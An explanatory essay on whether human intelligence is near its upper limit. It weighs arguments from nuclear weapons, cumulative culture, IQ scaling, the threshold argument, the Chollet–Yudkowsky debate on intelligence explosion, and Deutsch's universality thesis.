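# Is human intelligence already near its upper limit? What nuclear weapons, the internet and other human achievements can show

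## What it would mean for human intelligence to be near a limit

Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether human intelligence is close to the highest level any mind could reach. Outside universities, people usually approach the question through what humans have built. Humans have made nuclear bombs that can destroy a city and linked billions of people through one communications network. No other animal has done anything similar, so people ask how much smarter anything could be.

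On I'm a Scientist, a website where researchers answer school pupils' questions, someone asked whether human intelligence has an upper limit. One researcher said it doesn't, because technology keeps changing how people learn and intelligence is "a combination of everyone". Another disagreed, saying that biological trade-offs set a limit, since the brain already uses around 20% of the body's energy. Both could be right, because the first was talking about a society and the second about a brain.

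### Two conclusions from the same facts

People draw two conflicting conclusions from nuclear weapons and the internet, often at the same time. One is that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, because a mind that can do such things must be about as good as minds get. The other is that intelligence has few limits, because it has already come so far. But if intelligence can keep rising with little to stop it, any upper limit is far away, and it would be surprising if humans were already near it.

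Writers disagree about whether much greater intelligence than ours is possible. The forum post *How Smart Are Humans?* presents the argument that, because humans build computers and send things into space and animals cannot, the range of possible intelligence must be very wide, and it would be surprising if humans were at the top of it. Its author then doubts this argument, suspecting that language accounts for much of the difference. The blog Technically Exists (2018) also puts the maximum well above us, arguing that the least intelligence needed to start a civilisation is unlikely to be the most that physics allows. But Miles, in *We’re as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), considers the same gulf between humans and other animals and concludes that no species anywhere will ever evolve to be cleverer than us. Since the same facts lead to opposite conclusions, the arguments must rely on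 some further premise, usually an unstated one about how achievement depends on intelligence.

### One mind and many

*Individual intelligence* is the ability of one mind to learn, reason and solve new problems with its own resources. There are many other definitions. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) recalls that the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected about seventy from experts and found no two in full agreement. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the engineer François Chollet (2019), gives a definition close to the one above. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills or, in the plainer words of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, how quickly you can learn new ones. By this definition, someone who plays a game well after a hundred rounds shows more intelligence than someone who needed ten thousand to play equally well.

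*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations until no single person could have invented it. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) describes how each generation learns selectively from the one before, adds to what it has learned by recombining and filtering, and passes on a larger and better-adapted body of knowledge. Nobody needs to understand the whole, or even why a given part works. Traditional cooks in the Americas put wood ash into maize, which frees the niacin in it and so prevents pellagra, a deficiency disease. When interviewers asked about the ash, people said it was just their custom.

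Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, use the term *collective brain* for a population whose connected members jointly store, recombine and improve ideas. In their comparison with neurons, an invention doesn't need a lone genius, just as a thought doesn't need one particular brain cell.

A toaster is an everyday example of something nobody could make alone. *How to make a toaster* (Usborne, 2009) reports that an art student, Thomas Thwaites, tried to copy a shop model that cost £3.94 and had 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. His version, made from raw materials, had 28 parts and took nine months, about 2,000 miles of travel and almost £1,200. It worked for about half a second before the heating element melted. Even this depended on other people's work. He learned smelting from a fifteenth-century book, finished the job in a microwave oven, took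 plastic from illegally dumped rubbish and got nickel by melting down Canadian coins. Nothing in the story suggests that Thwaites was less intelligent than people who make toasters for a living, but they had suppliers, who had their own suppliers, and a few centuries of metallurgy to draw on.

A person's mental abilities always include some that came from other people, so anyone who wants to know how near a single human brain is to its limit has to decide how many of those to count. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams first separates intelligence from cultural knowledge. He writes that Plato was almost certainly more intelligent than most people alive today, yet most preschool children have a more accurate picture of the universe because they know that the Earth goes round the Sun. His next example makes the two look much harder to separate. Roman numerals offer no simple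 procedure for dividing C by IV, but the Indian-Arabic digits do, and anyone who learns them at school acquires a new ability as well as a new fact. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that individual smartness, by which they mean the ability to solve locally relevant problems, itself depends on what earlier generations worked out.

How much something affects the world is different from how intelligent it is. The influenza virus of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, though a virus has no nervous system and cannot reason. The yield of a hydrogen bomb depends on the physics of atomic nuclei, and it would be just as large if a much less intelligent species had needed another hundred thousand years to find out how to release it. A good deal of problem-solving ability can also have modest visible results. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do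 for us?* describes AI systems that settle long-open problems in mathematics, one of them 87 years old, while so far most people live much as they did and productivity grows at a decent but unremarkable rate. That may change.

### Four limits

"Near the limit" is an unfinished phrase until somebody says which limit. At least four different things go by that word.

The *task ceiling* is the best result that any mind could reach on a given task with the information available. No mind, however intelligent, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. *Irreducible error* is the error that no amount of reasoning can remove, because the outcome is partly random or the information is missing. Interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), the computer scientist Hector Zenil allowed for such error when he defined superintelligence as a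 system that makes flawless predictions "where predictions are possible". *Headroom* is the distance between the best human performance and the task ceiling, and for the coin it is zero.

The *biological limit* is the most that a brain made of neurons could achieve, in a body that must be born and fed. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* asks whether such a limit holds for all life as we know it, not just for humans. One suspected constraint is that a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. EarthSky explains, in its account of the psychologist Thomas Hills's work, that the pelvis could not change much without changing how people stand and walk. Miles's claim also concerns biology, though it is narrower than his title suggests. He argues that natural selection stopped rewarding extra cleverness once culture took over from biology. Even if he is right, brain tissue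 might still be capable of more, and his argument does not apply to machines.

Thinking takes time, energy and memory, so physics and computation limit any thinking thing, whatever it is made of. This limit is different from the task ceiling. *How Smart Are Humans?* separates the two in an exchange with a commenter who had called the record of human researchers abysmal because they overlook good published ideas for so long. It concedes that the record is abysmal compared with what the information would allow, but adds that this is little evidence of whether any feasible amount of computation would do much better. A thinker can have all the evidence and still be unable to work out what follows from it, and finding the simplest explanation for a large body of data is, in general, beyond any practical computer.

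There may also be a limit on understanding, meaning that some minds, or all minds, could never grasp certain truths however long they had. But defenders of *universality* hold that a mind past a certain point can in principle understand anything that is understandable. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* offers a possible example of such a limit in AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Towell writes that people can check its answers in a laboratory, but no human can follow how it got them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who cannot follow a calculation with thousands of interacting parts may lack only time and memory, which would be a computational limit.

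The same person can be at one of these limits and far from another. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, and an adult can learn in an hour never to lose. Perfect play on both sides ends in a draw, so against a perfect opponent that adult already gets the best possible result. Chess also has simple rules and no hidden information, yet the strongest human players lose to computer programs rated far above them, and nobody knows what perfect play would look like. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about Magnus Carlsen, the best-known chess player of his generation, calling him good only "with respect to human performance levels" (quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*). Even a tiny change in a task can make people much worse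 at it. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), people are quite good at spotting the shortest path through a set of points but terrible at spotting the longest.

### What "near" could be measured in

Even with the limit settled, distance needs a unit, and the choice of unit can reverse the answer.

The obvious measure of how close humans are to a limit is error rate. If the available information would let a perfect forecaster be right 70% of the time, and the best humans are right 68% of the time, then no mind could beat them by more than two percentage points. A second measure is speed, where there can be much room for improvement even when accuracy is already perfect. A patient person with a pencil can multiply two nine-digit numbers without a mistake, but a computer can do it many millions of times faster. A third measure is range, meaning how many kinds of problem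 a mind can solve at all.

Much of the dispute between Chollet and Towell is about what to measure. In a post that Towell quotes, Chollet calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and likens raising it to making a ball rounder when it is already nearly a sphere, so that further work hardly shows. He measures intelligence by how little experience a mind needs before it can cope with something new, and thinks humans are already close to the bound. Towell accepts this but objects that people can handle only a limited range of problems. He argues that people can hold only about seven items in mind together, and that a notebook does not help much, because someone who has written down 500 variables still has to relate them to each other a few at a time. Researchers struggled for decades to understand proteins, whose thousands of parts all interact, until AlphaFold.

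Chollet may well be right about efficiency and Towell about range, but neither measures how far human intelligence is from its upper limit. People built AlphaFold, so it counts in favour of human ability if the question includes what people achieve collectively, and against it only if the question is about an unaided individual.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) rejects models that rank minds on a single scale of intelligence, because a machine can be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* treats this objection as a quibble, like refusing to call any machine larger than a human because "largeness" is ill-defined. The reply is fair for comparisons, since a lorry is bigger than a person in height, weight and volume. But it does not help with limits, because nobody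 could say how near a person is to the greatest possible size without first choosing height, weight or volume.

IQ is a ranking, so it cannot serve as the missing unit of intelligence. Test publishers give the questions to a large sample of people, rank the raw scores, and fit that ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 15. A score of 130 therefore means that someone did better than about 98% of people. On the same curve, the top scorer out of eight billion would get roughly 195, whether humans were close to the upper limit of intelligence or far from it. People sometimes predict an AI with an IQ of 10,000. That score would be 660 standard deviations above the average, a rank that would require a population too large to exist. Towell also calls such a figure meaningless, but on the ground that intelligence, unlike height, is not a single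 quantity.

The reference point of the IQ scale also moves. Muthukrishna and Henrich mention the dramatic rise in IQ test scores over time. Publishers respond by resetting the average to 100, so the same IQ represents different performances in different decades. Miles overlooks this when he predicts that intelligent extraterrestrials will have an average IQ around "our 100". On a test scaled to their own population, they would average 100 however clever they were. A perfect raw score doesn't show that anyone has reached a limit of the mind either, because the test's designers decided where the questions stopped. The psychologist Edwin Boring admitted in 1923, as quoted by Brock, that "Intelligence is what the tests test", but he offered this only as a narrow starting point.

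We can measure how far something is from a maximum only if we know what the maximum is. We know it for noughts and crosses, because people have worked out perfect play. Zenil's group is trying to build a scale with a known maximum for prediction, using a mathematical theory of randomness as the standard instead of human performance. Nobody has worked out the best possible performance at designing a reactor or a computer network.

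## The argument from human achievement and the replies to it

Because the maximum possible intelligence is unknown, people usually assess human intelligence by what humans have already done. In the *argument from achievement*, they use the scale of those achievements to infer how high human intelligence is, or how high any intelligence could go. People rarely write the argument out. When they do, its two versions start the same way but differ on what a greater mind would find to do.

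### Both versions, step by step

The version that ends in few limits goes like this:

1. Humans have done things that no other animal comes near, such as setting off nuclear explosions and walking on the Moon.
2. Intelligence is what made the difference.
3. So humans are far more intelligent than other animals, and the range of possible intelligence is wide.
4. It would be a strange coincidence if the top of that range lay exactly where humans happen to be.
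5. So minds far more intelligent than ours are possible, and they could do things as far beyond us as a Moon landing is beyond a chimpanzee.

In the essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues mainly that intelligence made the difference for humans. He describes humans as squishy things with no claws, armour or venom, and fingers too weak to break a tree. He says that anyone who watched a film of a nuclear explosion and heard that an animal had caused it would never guess which one. Humans also cured smallpox, built aeroplanes, cultivated wheat and tamed fire, and Yudkowsky credits all of it to "one trick". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, likewise traces human dominance to our brains. He writes that every invention and theory has had to pass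 through a human intellect, and that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. In the text on the website Edge, he adds that brain power is not a fixed constant like the speed of light.

Every invention required human thought, but that doesn't show how much any one person contributed. Nor is it obvious that a single ability lies behind all these achievements. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn, in discussing AI systems, that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability elsewhere. Their warning applies less strongly here, because work on smallpox, wheat and rockets involves a much wider range of tasks than an IQ test does, but different people did that work, centuries apart.

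The version that puts humans near the top begins in the same way:

1. Humans have done things that no other animal comes near.
2. Intelligence is what made the difference.
3. Along the way humans acquired abstract language, science and a technology that builds on itself, and they can turn these on any sort of problem.
4. So nothing is left for a greater mind to do that differs in kind. It could only do the same things faster, more accurately or on a larger scale.
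5. So human intelligence is near the highest there can be.

Vinding's *Chimps, Humans, and AI* provides most of the material for the claim that no achievements different in kind from ours are left. He uses it to argue that future AI will not stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees, but he doesn't conclude that human intelligence is near its upper limit. He is right not to, because a mind that did in an afternoon what took physicists forty years would be very far ahead of them without having done anything different in kind.

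### What the bomb does to the odds

The existence of nuclear weapons, however astonishing, is strong evidence for one hypothesis over a rival only if it would be much more probable under that hypothesis. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, you multiply your earlier odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the fact under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

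Suppose there are two species, one near the ceiling of possible intelligence and the other far below it, and both are past whatever threshold a species must cross before its culture can accumulate. Suppose also that any species past the threshold will build a nuclear bomb once its culture has accumulated for long enough, unless something prevents it, such as an asteroid impact or a shortage of uranium. If each species has a 60% chance of success, learning that one of them has built a bomb gives no evidence about which one it was. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 60, or 1, so even odds stay even.

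The species near the ceiling may be somewhat more likely to survive long enough to build the bomb. If its chance is 66% and the other's is 60%, the ratio is 1.1, and the probability that the bomb-builder is the one near the ceiling rises from 50% to a little over 52%. The probability rises a lot only if the lesser species is very unlikely to build the bomb. If its chance is 6% and the other's is 60%, the ratio is 10 and the probability reaches about 91%. These figures are invented, but they show that the near-the-top version of the argument needs the premise that only a mind close to the ceiling could have produced the bomb. That premise is already most of the conclusion, and the existence of the bomb does not support it.

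The bomb shows that humans are at or above the level of intelligence needed to build one. Suppose that intelligence comes in ten levels, that a species is equally likely to be at any of them, and that building a bomb takes level 3. If a species builds a bomb, we can rule out levels 1 and 2. The chance that it is at level 9 or 10 rises from 20% to 25%, but so does the chance that it is at level 3 or 4. The bomb is therefore equally strong evidence for "barely good enough" and "nearly perfect". If building a bomb took level 9, it would prove that the species was near the top. To tell how close humans are to the ceiling, we would need to know how close the threshold is to it, and we can't learn that from the bomb.

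The bomb doesn't support the few-limits version either. For a given level of human ability, humans would build the same bomb in the same year whether the ceiling was just above that level or a thousand times higher.

How long humans took to build nuclear weapons might be more informative than the fact that they built them. Humans began farming roughly 12,000 years ago and had nuclear weapons by 1945. A much cleverer species might have needed a few centuries, and one barely intelligent enough to build them might have needed a million years. These figures are guesses, because we have no other civilisation to compare with ours.

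### One gap, seen once

The few-limits version also relies on the gap between humans and apes, which looks like direct evidence that a modest increase in brain brings an enormous increase in power. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards they live among, but they don't dominate the big cats, which quite often kill them. The writer, who admits to being no expert, knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in a region controls it.

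If power rose steadily with intelligence, chimpanzees ought to be more powerful than they are. The author infers that some divide separates humans from all other animals, and that crossing it mattered more than greater intelligence in itself. Whether there is another such divide above us is, for the author, an open question, and the author has seen no reason to be, say, 90% confident that there is. The objection does not count against the possibility of greater minds, but it weakens the inference that they would be as far beyond us in what they could do as we are beyond chimpanzees.

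### The threshold argument

Another argument for distant limits relies on the timing of civilisation, not on how impressive nuclear weapons are. Technically Exists' *How intelligent are we?* sets out this *threshold argument*. Evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees. Getting from there to human brains took only about 5 million years and minor changes. A process this gradual was unlikely to reach its natural end just as civilisation began.

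Civilisation then developed much faster than species evolve. The 12,000 years since farming began are about a quarter of one per cent of those 5 million, too short a time for natural selection to change the brain much. If less intelligent ancestors had been able to start a civilisation, they would have done so, and their descendants would be asking this question with less intelligence than we have. So humans must have roughly the minimum intelligence that civilisation requires. The post concludes that this minimum is unlikely to be the maximum that physics allows.

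Bostrom states the conclusion more bluntly in his 2014 book, as quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*. He writes that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and that we filled this niche because we got there first. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* cites a similar saying, that our species must have only just enough intelligence to dominate the planet, since less clever ancestors would have got there first if they had been able to.

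The argument works only if civilisation starts soon after a species becomes able to start one, but humans could have started one earlier if intelligence were all it took. An endnote in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) dates *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago and behavioural modernity to roughly 50,000 years ago. Levy thinks human intelligence has probably increased far less over that time than what people can do with it. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* puts the earliest known city at about 9,000 years ago and modern-style writing at perhaps 5,000. If the first members of our species were as bright as we are, people with our intelligence went without farming for about 94% of the species' history. Another commenter says that if an AI took 100,000 years to figure out how plants work, people would laugh at anyone who called it human-level.

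The threshold argument can still hold despite the 188,000-year delay between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms. On the crude assumption that intelligence rose at a steady rate over the 5 million years, the delay would account for about 4% of the rise, so humans would still be only a little above the minimum.

The delay before farming is harder to reconcile with the claim that humans are near the minimum intelligence farming requires. If people were intelligent enough to farm but still didn't, something else was missing, perhaps a large enough population, a suitable climate or enough stored knowledge. The date of the first farms then shows when that condition was met, but very little about how much intelligence farming required. A less intelligent ancestor a million years earlier might have farmed under the same conditions, in which case humans are well above the minimum.

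One commenter argues that early humans were not idle. They already had to cook and grind their food, using methods they learned from each other, so culture was building up long before there were farms. This explains the delay, but it would mean that the threshold that mattered was the one for accumulating culture, which our ancestors may have crossed long before they had brains like ours. *Limits to Learning*, a forum post about the limits of AI, holds that brains grew because complex social life, language and technology favored larger brains. That would also put modern humans above the minimum needed to accumulate culture, by an unknown amount.

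The last step of the threshold argument, from minimum to maximum, is reasonable unless something connects the two. Universality would connect them, because passing a single threshold would be enough to understand anything. Another commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that language may be all-or-nothing in this way. A mind that has it would be "cognitively complete", able to represent anything about the world and draw any inference from it, though speed and memory would still vary. If so, the least intelligent species able to start a civilisation might already have the greatest possible range of understanding, and could improve only in speed and memory. The threshold argument would then be right about the limits of speed and memory but wrong about the limits of understanding.

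### Culture as the explanation

Most of the arguments above assume that intelligence explains human success. Levy attacks that assumption. He calls it the *Martian model*, after the novel and film *The Martian*, in which a stranded astronaut survives on Mars by applying science to one problem after another. Levy attributes a scholarly version to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that humans spread across the planet because they alone have the general intelligence to cope with unfamiliar problems.

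Levy replies that no single human could have invented what it takes to live in the Arctic. The snow houses of the central Inuit stayed above 10°C inside when it was below −25°C outside, yet their walls stayed near freezing and didn't melt. He also cites well-equipped explorers who died because they lacked local knowledge. The techniques came from cumulative culture, and there may be too many for any one person to even learn. Choosing the better of two bows often takes only a little intelligence. He concludes that the problem-solving power we owe to our brains alone is not very much more impressive than that of gorillas or baboons.

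The conclusion goes further than the evidence. No one could work out alone how to live in the Arctic, which shows that individual intelligence isn't enough, but not that ours is close to a gorilla's. Levy himself reports that the explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters in the place where one of those expeditions had perished, and survived because the Netsilik Inuit taught him. A gorilla couldn't have learned what they taught, and the ability to learn is part of individual intelligence.

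*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) avoids this difficulty by using "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for the wider ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. A person can then gain a great deal of techne without becoming more intelligent.

*Limits to Learning* takes the cultural reply to its extreme and puts the difference in individual intelligence between chimpanzees and humans at "small to none". According to the post, evolution programmed humans to imitate relentlessly, and nearly everything clever that a person does is something somebody else worked out. Few people would even think of counting to a hundred if they weren't born among people who count. The post says this happened to humans and not to parrots or dolphins because some species had to be first. But it also says that larger artificial neural networks learn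 more from a given amount of data, and that the same is probably true of brains. Since human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' brains, this is a reason to expect a difference in individual intelligence between the two species.

A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* makes a similar objection, using calculus as the example. No baby is born knowing it, but many people can learn it and no monkey can. The post's author replies that nobody can get an animal to try. Animals have no motive to study mathematics, so their failure to learn it may be weak evidence that they can't. This reply is hard to refute or to test.

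Even a moderate form of the reply weakens both versions of the argument from achievement. If culture accounts for most of the distance between a chimpanzee and a physicist, nuclear weapons don't show that individual human minds are extraordinary, and the case that humans are near the upper limit loses its evidence. The few-limits version also loses support, because the ape–human gap no longer shows that a somewhat better brain brings a vast increase in power. Brains account for some of that gap, but achievements such as rockets don't show how much.

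The cultural reply casts doubt on proposed limits to intelligence but doesn't establish a new one. People with modest minds who shared knowledge well could have built the bomb whether the best possible mind was slightly or vastly better than theirs. The reply also doesn't show that people already use their brains' full capacity. *Limits to Learning* gives the example of literacy, which was rare for most of recorded history. Mass schooling later proved that the obstacle had been a lack of training, not genes, and the author suspects that better training would reveal more unused capacity.

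Levy is more cautious about machines than his attack on the Martian model might suggest. He argues that a machine with more raw intelligence than us might lack what made us successful but might not need it, just as humans outcompete birds without being able to fly. Culture is valuable partly because it makes up for individual weaknesses. For instance, people look for evidence that supports their own theories, and a scientific community copes with this by having rivals check each other. Engineers could build machines without that bias.

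Levy doubts that they could remove every such weakness. Even a choice of restaurant could depend on price, distance, the weather and countless other things, so any thinker needs shortcuts to decide what to ignore. He also thinks that some biases may be useful in a group, because a person who stubbornly defends a pet theory explores it more thoroughly than a neutral judge would. Still, he sees no obstacle in principle to machines having a cumulative culture of their own, and he allows that they might improve the process by which culture accumulates, which he calls a cultural ratchet. He doesn't claim to have shown that a rapid rise in machine intelligence won't happen, or that it would be harmless.

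### Steps that happen only once

To explain the gap, *How Smart Are Humans?* proposes that humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that no other species has, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times as intelligent. It suggests that this roughly fits everything we observe, and that it would not be surprising if orangutans with language eventually outcompeted humans without it. If language was a single jump from nothing to something, no later mind can make that jump again, and AI might give us "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

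Vinding develops this idea and adds a second jump, calling both zero-to-one differences. One is symbolic language, with the science that people built on it, and the other is technology that each generation improves. Chimpanzees have no physics, whereas humans can predict the motions of the planets very accurately, and a greater mind could at most make those predictions slightly more accurate. Biologists went from no understanding of evolution to a detailed one, which can also happen only once. Vinding emphasises that the leap came through culture, between early and modern humans, long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

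He also quotes the economist Robin Hanson on the fear that we will understand future machines no better than goldfish understand us. Hanson says goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly, and can work out a good deal about minds much more capable than their own.

A person can understand the general nature of a mind without being able to match it. *Limits to Learning* notes that anyone can predict that the game-playing program AlphaZero will beat a human at chess, even if they can't predict its moves. Knowing that it will win, and even roughly how it works, doesn't help the human win.

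What counts as a zero-to-one step also depends on how one describes it. Any achievement can happen for the first time only once. Writing, printing and calculus were all firsts, yet someone living before them could have said that the great leap, from no language to language, was already over. Vinding's choice of examples also favours his argument, because planetary motion is among the things science already predicts best. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points to cancer and ageing, where knowledge is far less complete, and suggests that we may not even know what our real problems are.

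MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives a concrete example. Someone in 1517 who saw the plans for a modern air conditioner could not have recognised them as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A greater mind might likewise have solutions that we wouldn't recognise as solutions. But the example can support Vinding equally well, because a patient teacher could have explained the missing law in 1517 without the learner needing a better brain.

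The strongest reply to the once-only idea accepts that culture made the difference but denies that humans are good at it. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* observes that it is notoriously hard to train a student to the level of an outstanding expert, whereas a machine could copy the expert. Two machine minds might even merge, which would avoid the misunderstandings that come from putting thoughts into words. On this view, human language is a primitive way to share knowledge, and something much better could exist.

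The post's author agrees that copying and speed would give machines most of the power on Earth if nothing held them back, but thinks it still matters whether their advantage comes from copying and speed or from overwhelming intelligence, because people could at least stop copies of a merely very clever system from talking to each other. Another commenter sees no real distinction, arguing that running a genius ten thousand times faster, on ten thousand processors at once, turns a difference in quantity into a difference in kind.

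*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* leaves open whether better sharing would matter so much, because the big difference may be between accumulating knowledge and not accumulating it. Human history gives some reason to think that the degree of accumulation matters too. Levy points out that literacy allowed knowledge to accumulate far beyond what memory alone could hold. People had been talking for a very long time by then, so at least one improvement in sharing changed what they could do long after the supposed once-only jump. Nobody knows how many more such improvements are possible.

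### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* turns the cultural reply into an argument about limits on individuals. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which a machine slightly better than humans designs a better machine, which designs a better one still. Chollet objects that most of our intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. A gifted person 10,000 years ago had no writing and probably knew one language of fewer than 5,000 words. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he writes. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world or solve its great problems in proportion to their IQs. He thinks our environment is what limits us at present, so he expects that a superhuman brain in a human body in the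 modern world would not achieve much more than a smart person does.

Yudkowsky replies to the essay passage by passage, often asking whether the same argument would prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon. Chimpanzees and mice also depend on their bodies and surroundings, and that didn't prevent a more capable species from appearing.

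This test works against the bare claim that depending on an environment keeps every mind at about our level, but less well against the cultural part of Chollet's case. Both men would expect humans to build rockets, and if culture explains why humans outdo chimpanzees, the fact that they do is not evidence about brains.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about exceptional individuals. He argues from genetics that geniuses can't differ very much from everyone else. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, and half the population carried each part. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to build up the ability. Complex mental machinery must therefore be common to the whole species, and people differ in smaller ways. This means we can learn little about the limits of minds in general from how much humans vary.

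He then makes an argument of the same form as the likelihood example above about John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues regarded him as exceptionally quick. Even if a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's, running a million times faster, could do enormous things, von Neumann himself would have been exactly as impressive as he was. His career is therefore not evidence for or against that possibility. This removes one of Chollet's arguments without supporting Yudkowsky's own expectations.

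Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go from scratch in three days and surpassed everything humans had learned about it. This disproves any general rule that a single system can't get much further on a problem than civilisation has. *Limits to Learning* replies that Go is a special case because a program can get as much practice as it needs by playing itself, whereas in most other areas of life, experience comes slowly and failures have serious consequences. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience but denies that anyone has shown it needs a lot. How much is needed is a question of fact, and the answer may well vary from one field to another.

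They also disagree about whether brains slow progress down. Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, with access to computers but without any new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that other constraints might limit the speedup to fiftyfold, but he can't believe that progress wouldn't speed up at all. The figure of fifty is arbitrary, but Chollet's claim requires the true figure to be close to one, which is hard to believe when so much of research consists of people thinking.

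Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that civilisation combines minds badly. Every child has to start from nothing, because nobody can copy knowledge from one brain into another. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. One game proves little, but it suggests that adding brains to a group is a poor substitute for improving the links between them. If Chollet is right that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, then its inefficiency is a reason to expect that something could do better.

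Chollet still credits external tools in the later post that Towell discusses, arguing that they can give people most of a machine's advantages in speed and memory. His view there that humans are already nearly optimal learners is compatible with the 2017 essay, because even a nearly perfect learner might achieve little more than an ape with nobody to learn from. But anyone who holds both views has to give up the argument from achievement, because what people have built would then depend mostly on civilisation and could not show how good the brain is. The evidence Towell cites for Chollet's later view is instead how well people solve unfamiliar puzzles after seeing only a few examples.

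## Theoretical limits on any mind

Mathematics and physics might show how much better a mind could be, which human achievements don't. The most ambitious claim about human intelligence, that people can already understand anything any mind could, also comes from these fields.

### From Turing's machine to universal explainers

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works along a paper tape, one square at a time. At each square it reads a symbol, writes a symbol and moves left or right, following a finite table of rules. One such machine might add numbers and another might sort a list. Turing proved that a single *universal* machine can do the work of all of them. Its tape holds a coded copy of another machine's rule table, followed by that machine's data. The universal machine looks up the rule that applies, carries it out and repeats the process. It takes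 longer than the machine it imitates but gets the same answer. This is why one laptop can run both a chess program and a spreadsheet without being rewired. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper could follow the same steps.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), the physicist David Deutsch argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can compute anything that any other computer can. He concludes that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence could, limited only by speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalise.

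His book *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in the forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, uses the same idea against the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper already do. If we lack something no aid could supply, part of the world is inexplicable, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural. He concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. Fourmilab's review of the book compares the arrival of the human brain to a phase transition, an abrupt change like water freezing.

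Deutsch's argument about the supernatural is weak. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Likewise, something might obey ordinary laws and be explainable by some other mind, even if humans could never explain it. Deutsch can answer that humans are explainers and chimpanzees are not, but the dispute is about whether humans can explain everything.

Deutsch also relies on a distinction between hardware and software that Turing's proof doesn't cover. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with the writer Sam Harris (Harris, 2016), he guesses that a chimpanzee's brain has room for the knowledge of how to learn a language, and that some future surgery could put it there. By his own account, humans differ mainly in their program. Turing's result guarantees that a person could carry out the steps of any program they were given, but not that they would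 ever have found the program themselves or would understand its purpose.

The same result would apply even to an insect with enough paper. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years, which could perhaps come to understand human civilisation. No such ant will ever exist, and most of its understanding would be in the notebooks. Defenders of universality reply that humans, unlike ants, can learn to follow a program and worked out how to do so themselves. Many of them conclude that no greater intelligence would differ from ours in kind. They argue that people can write down ideas too big for their working memory, so a superintelligence would be something like a brilliant human with a faster brain, a larger memory and a longer attention span.

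### Finite minds

A true universal machine needs an endless tape, so no brain or computer is one. A commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* infers that a real mind's quantitative limits become qualitative ones, because some theories will be too big for it to hold. Another commenter replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it.

A person computing by hand would still be limited by time, however much paper they had. Someone who carried out one step a second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion steps. The Foresight Institute guesses that a person running an AI program by hand would be about a quadrillion times slower than the machine. At that rate, work that takes the machine one second would take the person more than 30 million years.

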